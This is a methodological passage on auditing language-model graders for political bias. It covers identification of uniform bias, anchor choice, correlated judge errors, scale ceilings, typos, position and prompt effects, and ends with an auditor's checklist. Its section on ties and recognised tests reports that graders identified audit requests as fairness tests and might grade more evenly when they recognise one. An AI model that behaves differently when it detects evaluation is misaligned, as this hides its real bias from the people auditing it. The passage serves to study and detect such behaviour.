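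Robitzsch's argument that invariance is not sufficient applies fully to a grader, because a grader that penalises one side on every criterion can still pass the invariance tests. The argument that invariance is not necessary applies to the texts but not to the grader. A rubric's criteria together define quality more than they reflect a single cause, since an argument can be civil but badly supported. In a particular collection, right-leaning texts might really be less civil than left-leaning texts of the same overall quality. An accurate grader would then fail the scalar test, and removing civility from the comparison would discard a real difference.

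The rubric is meant to apply identically to both political sides, so two equally civil texts should get the same civility score on average. A person's sex may legitimately affect how they answer a question about themselves, but an argument's political side should not affect how a grader applies the rubric. Invariance is therefore necessary when the comparison holds constant the quality that each criterion is supposed to measure, but not when it holds constant only the factor that the criteria share.

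An auditor who finds that scalar invariance fails on natural texts should therefore ask a politically balanced panel to score the same texts on the same criteria, and fit the same model to the panel's scores. If the panel also scores right-leaning texts 0.4 points lower on civility at equal overall quality, the texts are probably the cause. If the panel shows no such gap, the grader is the more likely cause, and matched pairs of texts that people have rated as equally civil can confirm this.

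## Why a bias shared by every item or every grader goes undetected

Without outside information about quality, an auditor can only compare a grader's scores with one another, and a bias that is the same everywhere leaves no difference to find. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Grading more texts does not help, because a uniform bias and a real difference in quality would produce the same scores.

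### What the scores leave open

For each item j, and for any number c,

score gap = quality gap + bias_j = (quality gap + c) + (bias_j − c)

An auditor can add any amount to the quality gap and subtract it from every bias without changing the predicted scores. Chen and colleagues note that this shift is the only ambiguity for pass/fail items with uniform bias, provided the test has at least three items. With enough texts, the auditor can learn everything else, including how the bias differs from item to item.

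If some items separate good texts from bad ones more sharply than others, the part of the bias proportional to that sharpness is undetectable, as Wallin and Huang (2026) show in a review of DIF methods. In the previous section's civility example, the gaps on the other four criteria, between 0.4 and 0.6 points, were proportional to the loadings, so the factor model attributed them to quality. But the scores would be the same if both sides' texts were equally good and the grader had taken those amounts off one side's scores. The bias in the overall score would then be 0.54 points, not 0.08.

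### A case with four topics

Suppose many writers each submit four arguments from one political side, one each on rent control, carbon taxes, immigration and policing. Each topic is an item, and each writer's total score is out of 40. All figures are illustrative.

If the grader adds 0.5 points to left-leaning arguments on all four topics, a left-leaning set that deserves 24 gets 26. An auditor who matches sets on the grader's total, as exam boards often do with Mantel-Haenszel, compares this set with a right-leaning set that deserves 26. Both sets average 6.5 on every topic, so the auditor finds no bias.

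Now suppose the grader adds 0.5 to the left-leaning set's score on three topics and nothing on policing. The set's total is 25.5, so the auditor matches it with a right-leaning set that averages 6.375 per topic. The left-leaning set scores 6.5 on each of the three biased topics and 6.0 on policing, so the auditor reports a bias of +0.125 on each of the three and −0.375 on policing. The largest reported bias is on the only topic that the grader marks fairly. If the auditor leaves the tested topic out of the total, the figures become +0.17 and −0.5, and the largest reported bias is still on policing.

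Matching on the total amounts to assuming that the biases average zero. Another common assumption is that most topics have no bias. The table shows the biases implied by each assumption, with topics in the order above and positive numbers favouring the left.

| True bias | If biases average zero | If most topics are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, −0.375 | 0, 0, 0, −0.5 |
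| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 |

In every row, both premises give the correct differences in bias between topics. In the second row, for example, the grader favours the left by 0.5 points more on rent control than on policing under either premise. An auditor with no outside information can safely report these relative biases, but not which topic is graded fairly.

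### Choosing an anchor

An auditor can determine the biases by choosing an anchor, an item whose bias is fixed at zero. If the auditor knows that the grader marks policing fairly, the other three biases follow. But the anchor must actually be unbiased. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose biases are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who uses the fifth question as the anchor gets −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three fair questions look biased in the opposite direction, one group looks 0.8 logits more able than it is, and the model fits the data just as well as it would with a fair anchor.

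Using several anchors gives a partial check. If the auditor treats both rent control and policing as fair, the scores are inconsistent with that assumption, because the two biases differ by 0.5. But rent control and carbon taxes share the same bias, so an auditor who picks those two finds no inconsistency.

Political anchors are also hard to find, since a topic on which left and right agree has no left-leaning or right-leaning texts. The auditor could ask each writer for an argument on a non-political question, such as whether to abolish daylight saving time, and use its score as the anchor. This assumes that left- and right-leaning writers who argue equally well about daylight saving time also argue equally well about politics. Such an anchor doesn't help when one language model writes for both sides, because the evaluator wants to know whether that model argues better for one of them.

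### Letting the data choose

Exam analysts often choose anchors by testing each item against all the others and keeping the four that show the least DIF. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, simulated this method on 40-item tests. When 40 per cent of the items favoured the same group, the method wrongly flagged up to 25 per cent of the fair items, because it relies on biases cancelling out. The error grew with the number of test-takers, since a larger sample makes the false differences more statistically significant.

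Strobl and colleagues propose searching for an anchor point instead of anchor items. Their method shifts one group's item difficulties along the scale and, at each position, measures the distance between the two groups on every item. It picks the position where these distances are most unequal according to the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. The index is highest when one item has all the DIF and the rest have none.

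When three of the four topics are biased, the index reaches 0.75, its maximum for four items, at the position where policing is the only biased topic. It has a smaller peak of 0.25 at the true position. The researchers recommend reporting the whole plot, not just the highest peak. Here, the whole plot would alert the auditor to the second possible explanation. If all four topics have the same bias, the index is zero at every position, so the plot doesn't reveal the bias.

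The researchers also simulated tests in which 60 per cent of the items had the same bias. Most methods mistook the biased majority for the fair items. The researchers counted a method as correct whether it flagged the majority or the minority as biased, reasoning that both results described the data equally well. An auditor can't accept both, because in one the grader favours the left on three topics and in the other it penalises the left on one.

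### Least absolute deviations

Chen and colleagues use a related rule that needs no anchor. Among all the explanations that fit the scores equally well, they choose the one with the smallest total bias, ignoring signs. If the items are equally sharp, this means choosing the c that minimises

Σ |bias_j − c|

which is the median of the biases. The rule produced the last column of the table. Unlike most procedures that select anchors, the method gives valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item.

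Given enough data, the method finds the true biases if more than half the items are fair and all are equally sharp. If the sharpest item is twice as sharp as the least sharp, the method is guaranteed to work only when more than two-thirds of the items are fair. Fewer fair items are needed when the biases are in opposite directions, but if they are all in the same direction, the method fails once half or fewer of the items are fair. For example, with a bias of 0.5 on two of the four topics, every c from 0 to 0.5 gives the same total, so the rule does not determine c.

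In simulations with 25 questions, the method kept false discoveries below 5 per cent even when 14 questions were biased, but 8 of these favoured one group and 6 the other. If all 14 had favoured the same group, the median question would have been biased.

### Does a political lean touch every topic?

Exam boards can reasonably expect most questions to be fair, because experts write and review them and a fault usually comes from the wording of one question. But a grader's biases on different topics all come from the same model, so they are more likely to be in the same direction.

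The TwinViews study of reward models found that right-leaning statements were at a disadvantage on 14 of 15 topics. An auditor who assumed that most topics were fair would have set the median topic's bias to zero, and about half the topics would then have seemed to favour the right.

Language models' own opinions show a similar pattern. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compared six models' answers with those of American survey respondents. Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that strongly divide the parties. If the models graded as they answered, a method that takes the majority of graders as correct would treat a left lean as neutral.

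But the lean may be less uniform on concrete decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 language models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and their answers leaned left. On actual Swiss referendums, the models agreed most with centrist parties. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A grader with that habit would oppose both repealing a rent cap and introducing a carbon tax, so it would lean left on one topic and right on the other.

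Opinions are only indirect evidence about grading, since a grader can disagree with an argument and still mark it fairly. Still, an auditor has no good reason to assume that most topics are fair or that their biases cancel out. Wallin and Huang describe widespread or mostly one-directional DIF as an unsolved problem for methods without anchors. They advise reporting how the conclusions change under different plausible assumptions, rather than choosing the assumption that fits best.

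### How matched pairs solve the problem

Matched pairs remove the ambiguity by setting the quality gap to zero. In the case above, they correctly show a bias of 0.5 on three topics and 0 on policing. They would also show the bias if it were 0.5 on all four topics.

In exchange, the auditor has to assume that the texts are equally good, which the grader's scores cannot confirm. The same ambiguity remains, but it now concerns the texts, which people can rate without relying on the grader. If their ratings show that the average quality gap is smaller than 0.2 points, the true average bias is within 0.2 points of the estimate, apart from sampling error.

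The auditor may not need pairs on every topic. If pairs on rent control show a bias of 0.5 points towards the left, and the natural texts show that the grader favours the left by 0.5 points less on policing than on rent control, then the bias on policing is zero. This works only if the grader treats constructed and natural texts alike. Any error in the rent-control estimate also carries over to the other topics.

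### Answers of known correctness

Texts whose quality is known from an outside source can also serve as anchors. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, used such anchors to study whether graders change their scores when they see other AI agents' comments on an answer. For 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, graders rated one correct and one incorrect answer on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings from four small open-weight models, with and without the answer key.

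| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| With the key | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

The graders gave a 4 or a 5 to 97.5 per cent of the correct answers when they had the answer key, but to only 73.3 per cent without it. The statistical model of the ratings did not reveal this weakness. Its estimates were stable and passed the usual checks, which test whether the computation has converged, not whether the scores measure quality. Guerra and colleagues recommend setting aside some items of known quality and distrusting the scale if the grader does poorly at telling the good ones from the bad. More capable graders would probably do better without the key because they would know more of the answers.

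The study's use of the anchors also has a weakness: the researchers fixed their quality scale using ratings made with the key, but the graders rated the answers under study without it. The table shows that the key changes how graders use the scale, so the anchor ratings come from a different grading task. An auditor should have the grader mark the anchors under the same conditions as the other texts. Otherwise a political bias could affect the ratings of the real arguments without showing up in the anchor ratings, where the grader only compares a text with the key.

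For a political audit, the anchors could be true and false factual claims, with some of each convenient for the left and some for the right. Suppose the grader gives true claims an average of 8.0 on the left and 7.5 on the right, and false claims 3.0 and 2.5. If the claims are equally clear and well known, the half-point gap is bias. Familiarity matters because a grader may give a lower score to a true claim it does not recognise. These anchors test only accuracy, so they would not reveal a bias in the scores for clarity or treatment of objections.

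### Biases that graders share

The same problem arises when an auditor compares several graders on the same texts. Each grader's score gap is the quality gap plus that grader's bias, so the auditor can see how the graders' biases differ but not any bias they all share.

Biases are easier to notice when they push graders in different directions. In Guerra and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B tended to rate the same answer higher when it saw correct comments from other agents and lower when it saw incorrect ones. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite. Comparing these graders shows that at least some of them react to the comments, but it doesn't show which reaction is appropriate.

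Graders share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. With n graders and an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent graders that would carry as much information is

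n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, it is 1.4. Errors correlated about as strongly among leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40), so choosing graders from different companies made little difference. Leading models' errors correlated much less with those of small open-weight models (0.07), but adding the small models to a panel does not always make its majority verdict more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* similarly found that mixing model families under one shared prompt did not make errors independent.

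Shared errors can also have a direction. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models' answers carried about as much information as two independent votes. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes were incorrect answers of "contradiction", although only 16.5 per cent of the items were contradictions. Statistical methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

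Many models share political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models clearly on the left, and the eighth, Grok, was not significantly different from neutral. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models leaned the same way on 8 of 24 issues. Neither study measured political bias in grading, but if these leanings affected grading, comparing the nine models could not reveal the direction of the bias on those eight issues. On the other 16, disagreement between the models could reveal that some were biased, but not which ones.

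### When language models agree with each other but not with people

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) suggests another way models may share a bias. Contreras asked 25 models about their own behaviour and then collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies, except those from their own provider's models. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

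On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the graders' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the graders' ratings remained after adjusting for length and formatting. An evaluator who checked the self-descriptions only against the graders' ratings would have thought them fairly accurate. The self-descriptions may match the graders' ratings more closely because language models share a concept of a responsive assistant, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they grade others.

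The evidence for such a shared idea is weak. The difference between the two correlations was significant at p = 0.04, without correction for testing five traits, and Contreras calls the result "suggestive, not established". The other four traits showed no such pattern, and the graders and people agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51. But random error in the human ratings does not explain the difference, because correcting for unreliability raises the correlation of 0.18 only to about 0.26.

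Whatever the explanation, the discrepancy showed up only because people had also rated the replies. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that graders share. For a political audit, the set must include texts from both sides, rated by a politically balanced panel, but it can be fairly small. If the differences between grader and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 independent texts per side give a standard error of 0.14 for the difference between sides. That is enough to detect a shared bias of about 0.4 points with 80 per cent power.

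## How an audit can create a bias or hide one

An auditor can match texts carefully, use trusted human ratings and still get the wrong answer. The cause may be the scoring scale, typing errors in the texts, the format of the test or the grader's prompt. Some of these faults make the grader appear to have a bias it does not have, and others hide a real one. The auditor can often predict the direction of the error and check for it.

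### Scores near the ends of the scale

Suppose a grader adds 2 points to any argument that carries a party label, up to a maximum score of 10. An auditor adds the label to two arguments. The right-leaning one rises from 6 to 8, but the left-leaning one starts at 9 and can rise only to 10. The label's effect is 1 point larger on the right-leaning argument, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the grader rewards the label more on right-leaning texts.

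The effect looks smaller on the side whose scores are closer to the limit, which is the side with the better texts for a bonus and the side with the weaker texts for a penalty.

The same limit can hide a bias in matched pairs. Suppose the grader's judgements of some strong arguments are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 10 for the left and 9.5 for the right. If the grader reports everything above 10 as 10, the average scores are 9.6 and 9.3, so a bias of 0.5 points appears as 0.3. Scores this high do occur. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored ten models' answers to MT-Bench from 1 to 10, and the average was 9.58.

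Rounding can also create false interactions, where one attribute's effect wrongly appears to depend on another attribute. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used 150 constructed datasets in which attributes such as gender and religion each affected a model's answers but never interacted. With continuous answers, the paper's test reported an average of 0.09 false interactions per dataset. When the answers were rounded to a questionnaire's scale, the test reported at least one false interaction in 20 per cent of datasets, although it was designed for a rate of 5 per cent. Three older methods did so in at least 73 per cent.

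The auditor can check for this fault by counting how many scores on each side are at the limit, then repeating the analysis on texts with scores well away from it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this for a drop in scores on a scale that ended at 5. The drop was somewhat larger near the top, as a ceiling effect would predict. But scores away from the top fell by 0.23 points on average, so the ceiling could not explain the whole drop.

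If many scores are at the limit of the scale, the auditor can use a censored model, which treats a 10 as "10 or more", or an ordinal model, which does not assume that the steps between scores are equal. Katoch and colleagues warn that assuming equal steps can reverse the direction of an estimated effect. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) expresses the effect as a change in the probability of reaching each score. An auditor who checks only whether scores reach a pass mark estimates just one of these changes. *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) offers a simpler estimator for the same problem.

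These models cannot recover information that the scores do not contain. If the left-leaning text always gets a 10, the label could be worth 1 point or 4, and the model's estimate depends on its assumptions. Adding texts of middling quality works better. If the evaluator only wants to know how many points each side gains in practice, the uncorrected figures of 2 and 1 are right.

A grader that rarely gives the lowest score can also raise the effective floor. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models encourage users to form attachments to them, subtracts scores in a control condition from scores in a test condition. In the control condition, the main grader averaged 0.29, while a second grader, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.21. This left less room for a difference, and in one set of 24 tests, the number of significant results fell from 22 to 12. For both Claude models, the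 estimated effects became negative. Yet the two graders ranked the evaluated models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. An auditor should therefore look at the average score in each condition as well as the difference.

### Scores that crowd the middle or a few values

Some graders avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score 597 clock drawings, which are used to test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. But 92 per cent of its scores were within a point of the human score, so an ordinary agreement check would have missed the problem. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised the share of 5s it scored correctly from 22 to 52 per cent, but raised the share of 0s only from 35 to 41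 per cent.

These were images, but the essay audit described earlier also found that some graders compress the scale. Compression can look like a bias against the side with the better texts. Suppose experts give left-leaning arguments an average of 8 and right-leaning ones 6, and the grader moves every score a fifth of the way towards 5.5. The averages become 7.5 and 5.9. An auditor who subtracts the experts' averages from the grader's will find that left-leaning arguments lose 0.5 points and right-leaning ones only 0.1, an apparent bias of 0.4 points against the left.

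An auditor can check for this by calculating the grader's average error at each expert score, separately for each side. If compression is the only fault, the average error at each score will be the same for both sides. In matched pairs, compression does not create a bias, but it shrinks a real one, here by a fifth.

Graders may also use only a few of the available scores. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, 75 to 99.6 per cent of the scores were multiples of five. Two responses got the same score about as often as they would on a scale with only 7 to 10 equally used levels.

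Rounding can exaggerate or hide a small bias, depending on where the scores fall. Suppose a grader judges left-leaning texts 1 point out of 100 better than their counterparts, then rounds to the nearest five. If a left-leaning text and its counterpart would get 73 and 72, the grader reports 75 and 70, and the bias looks like 5 points. If they would get 76 and 75, both score 75 and the bias disappears. Over texts of varied quality, these errors cancel out and the average difference is about 1 point. Twenty texts from one template may all fall on the same side of a rounding boundary, so the auditor should vary their quality.

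The numbers or labels on a scale can also affect the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the scale, converts the new scores back, and checks whether they differ from the original scores by more than repeated scores on the original scale differ from each other. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) found that when a model had to answer A or B, its answers depended on which meaning each letter had, and this effect was as large as the signal they wanted to measure. To correct for it, they asked every question twice, with the meanings swapped, and averaged the results.

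### Typing errors and missing punctuation

If one side's texts come from social media and the other's from edited articles, the two sides will differ in how they spell and punctuate. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested how spelling and punctuation errors affect graders that look for social bias. They used 3,822 responses to questions that could invoke a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The grader judged whether each response pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers counted "neither" as neutral and either name as biased.

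They then added typing errors to about 30 per cent of the words and asked again. The table shows how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| Grader | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama originally called 55 per cent of the responses neutral, which is too small a majority to explain the imbalance. About 11 per cent of its neutral verdicts changed to biased, while about 0.1 per cent of its biased verdicts changed to neutral. When the researchers combined typing errors with informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama's imbalance appeared in 41 of the 42 question templates. Removing only punctuation and capitals had less effect, changing 0.7 to 4.3 per cent of verdicts. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant.

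Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the person named was the one the stereotype would target. Their results therefore show that errors make weaker graders report more bias, but they don't show that the extra verdicts go against any particular group. They also did not have people confirm that the altered texts kept their meaning.

In a political audit, typing errors can create a false bias if one side's texts contain more of them. The direction of that bias depends on the rubric. A grader scoring prejudice may give that side higher scores, whereas a grader scoring clarity will probably give it lower ones. The auditor can correct spelling and punctuation in copies of both sides' texts and grade them again. If the gap shrinks, the errors caused part of it. That part is a bias if the rubric is not supposed to count such errors.

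### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

The format of an audit can also affect its result. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

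The study used 12 applications in each area, each submitted under 40 names chosen to suggest a race and gender. Three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5) rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study made 40,726 requests, including those for the additional tests.

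The researchers planned 36 comparisons across four demographic groups, three areas and three formats. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The main test was whether the difference between Black and white applicants in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.17, which was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one.

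The researchers planted differences in the triage rankings to test whether the audit could have found a bias. The audit estimated differences of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48. It estimated those of 0.05 and 0.10 as 0.03 and 0.08, with intervals that included zero. The audit could therefore detect large biases in the rankings, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. The researchers used the differences from the charitable-aid benchmark as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The table shows which results rule out a difference of that size between Black and white applicants.

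| Format and area | Estimated difference (95% interval) | Conclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring | 0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | Could reliably detect only 0.132 positions or more | No |
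| Ranking, triage | Could reliably detect only 0.232 positions or more | No |

The hiring rating passes the equivalence test because the test uses the 90 per cent interval, which ends at 0.084. Its 95 per cent interval extends slightly beyond the 0.090 margin. The hiring ranking passes only because the researchers ranked another 12,000 applications after their first estimate was too imprecise. They disclosed this and had fixed the margin before collecting the extra data.

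"Conclusive" here means that the result rules out an effect as large as the published one, but not a smaller effect. In lending, the models rated applications with Black names slightly higher, and that difference would be significant if it were the only test (p ≈ 0.002). The study also allowed ties in its rankings, so it does not show what happens when a model has to rank one of two identical applications above the other.

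### Ties and recognised tests

In some groups of four, the applications were identical except for names that suggested different races. All five models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. The models also tied every group in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, but they never tied all four when the applications differed in quality. The ties therefore show only that the models rank otherwise identical applications equally when the instructions allow it. They could hide a racial preference that appears when the applications differ in quality.

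The models also identified these groups as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request was for. The table shows how often the models labelled it a test of fairness or bias.

| Applications in the request | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
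| Different quality, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, same race | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, so its 74 per cent is a false alarm, probably caused by including "a test of fairness" among the options. An auditor who wants to know whether a grader recognises a test should ask an open question.

A grader that recognises a test may mark more evenly than usual, which would hide a bias. The study can't show whether this happened, because the requests that models recognised were also the ones with identical applications. But when a request contained only one application, no model described it as a fairness test in answer to the open question, which is another reason to send each text in a separate call. The auditor can also compare the estimate from obvious pairs with one from natural texts, although a difference between them could have other causes.

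### Position and composition

If the real evaluation asks the grader to compare texts side by side, the audit has to do so too, and an effect of text order can then be mistaken for political bias. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of applications of different quality, being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

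The preferred position varies between graders. Gondara and colleagues measured it by showing each pair in both orders. Let v₁ be the margin in favour of the first-listed text when the left-leaning text comes first, and v₂ the margin in favour of the first-listed text when the right-leaning one does. Then

v₁ = b + q and v₂ = b − q

where q is the preference for the left-leaning text and b is the preference for the first position. If v₁ is 0.7 and v₂ is 0.3, then q is 0.2 and b is 0.5. An auditor who always listed the left-leaning text first would report a bias of 0.7 instead of 0.2. On a scale from −2 to 2, b was −0.33 for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which preferred the second position, and 0.89 for Nemotron, which preferred the first.

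A consistent grader can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two graders that had a severe position bias even though their repeated judgements had a reliability above 0.95.

Problems with composition are harder to notice, and Vohra and Ravikiran found one in their own study. To test whether wording mattered, they rephrased the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications. With the new wording, applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower than those with white names, which looked like strong evidence that a small change in wording could produce discrimination.

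The Black and white names were on different applications. The researchers had assigned names by a fixed rotation, and because of a numerical coincidence, each application received only some of the names. Under the original wording, the applications shown with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with white names 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.06).

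The same thing could happen in a political audit. Suppose an auditor numbers the texts, puts the Republican label on every even-numbered one and alternates between two templates in the same order. Every Republican label then falls on the second template, and any weakness in that template looks like a bias against Republicans. A false bias of this kind can favour either party. The auditor can check for it by counting how often each label appears with each topic, template, writer and position. The counts should be equal for both labels, including in every subset that the auditor analyses separately.

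### Examples in the grader's prompt

Evaluators often include a few marked examples in a grader's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested how the verdicts in these examples affect Llama 3.1 8B when it accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. They put four examples in each prompt and had the model grade the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Human markers accepted 56.5 per cent of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5 per cent of the MSVD-QA answers.

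| Examples marked "accept" | Grader's acceptance rate, NExT-QA | Grader's acceptance rate, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance pushed the grader's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but an equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the grader already tended to accept, so the first skew reinforced that tendency while the second had to overcome it, though they didn't measure this directly. They also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the set skewed towards acceptance had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other graders or rubrics.

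Leniency can also hide a bias. Suppose a grader passes 50 per cent of left-leaning arguments and 38 per cent of equally good right-leaning ones. New examples then lower its pass mark so that 86 per cent of the left-leaning arguments pass. If its judgements are normally distributed, 78 per cent of the right-leaning ones will pass. The gap falls from 12 points to 8, although the bias in the grader's judgement is the same.

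Examples in the prompt might also create a political bias if most of the accepted ones come from one side. The study did not test this, but an auditor can check by swapping which side the accepted and rejected examples come from and grading the same texts again. The prompt should have equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples from each side.

The choice of examples matters even when their verdicts are balanced. With a single example in the prompt, the video system's measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53 to 71 per cent, depending on the example. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over at least four sets of examples. This advice applies to audits that make claims about the grader in general. If the evaluation always uses one fixed prompt, the auditor should test that prompt.

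### Repeated scores that disagree

A grader can give different scores to the same text even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded 23 students' programming assignments five times. GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave 65 per cent of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of 1, did so for only 13 per cent.

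Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero, keeping the model version constant. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 per cent. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also changed some verdicts, but the changes mostly averaged out, and the same models topped its leaderboards in all ten runs.

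The most severe instability was in Zhu and Zhang's study, where a model judged partly completed solutions to arithmetic problems. Before starting, the researchers required repeated rankings to correlate at 0.90 or more, but the correlation was 0.40. In a second attempt, they required identical requests sent a day apart to agree at 0.99, but the agreement was 0.78. They stopped both times without testing their hypothesis.

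In later tests, agreement was nearly the same within a day (0.805) as between days (0.800), so overnight changes to the model are an unlikely explanation. The task was also unusually hard, because many solutions were almost equally good. They estimate that a pilot with about 2 per cent of the calls would have revealed the problem.

Random instability in a grader's verdicts favours neither side, but it makes a real bias harder to detect. It can also mislead an auditor who compares the grader's consistency on each side, because verdicts on borderline texts flip more often. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model gave a probability that each answer met a criterion. Over five runs, its verdict changed only for answers with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If more right-leaning arguments are near the pass mark, the grader will seem less reliable on the right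 even if it treats both sides alike.

### A checklist for the auditor

1. **Run a pilot.** Grade about 20 texts from each side five times, with the prompt and settings of the real evaluation. Use the results to estimate the variation between repeats.
2. **Tabulate the pilot scores by side.** If many are at a limit or on a few values, add texts of middling quality and plan an ordinal analysis.
3. **Compare the texts' surfaces.** Count spelling and punctuation errors on each side, and prepare corrected copies if the counts differ.
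4. **Check the assignment.** Before grading, confirm that each side appears equally often with every topic, template, writer and label.
5. **Match the format of the evaluation.** If it scores texts singly, do the same. If it compares them, show every pair in both orders and follow the same rule on ties.
6. **Check the examples in the prompt.** Exchange the sides of the accepted and rejected examples and see whether the gap changes.
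7. **Test the audit itself.** Include placebo pairs and planted differences, with at least one planted difference as small as the margin.
8. **Grade everything in random order.** Score a few fixed texts at intervals during the run to detect a change in the grader.
9. **Repeat the analysis.** Leave out scores near the limits, then use the corrected copies, then leave out each topic and template in turn. An estimate that changes sharply at one of these steps probably depends on the fault that the step removes.
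10. **Classify every null result.** Call it conclusive only if the 90 per cent interval lies within the margin. Otherwise, report the smallest bias that the audit could have detected.

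## Checking the graders used in evaluations of political even-handedness

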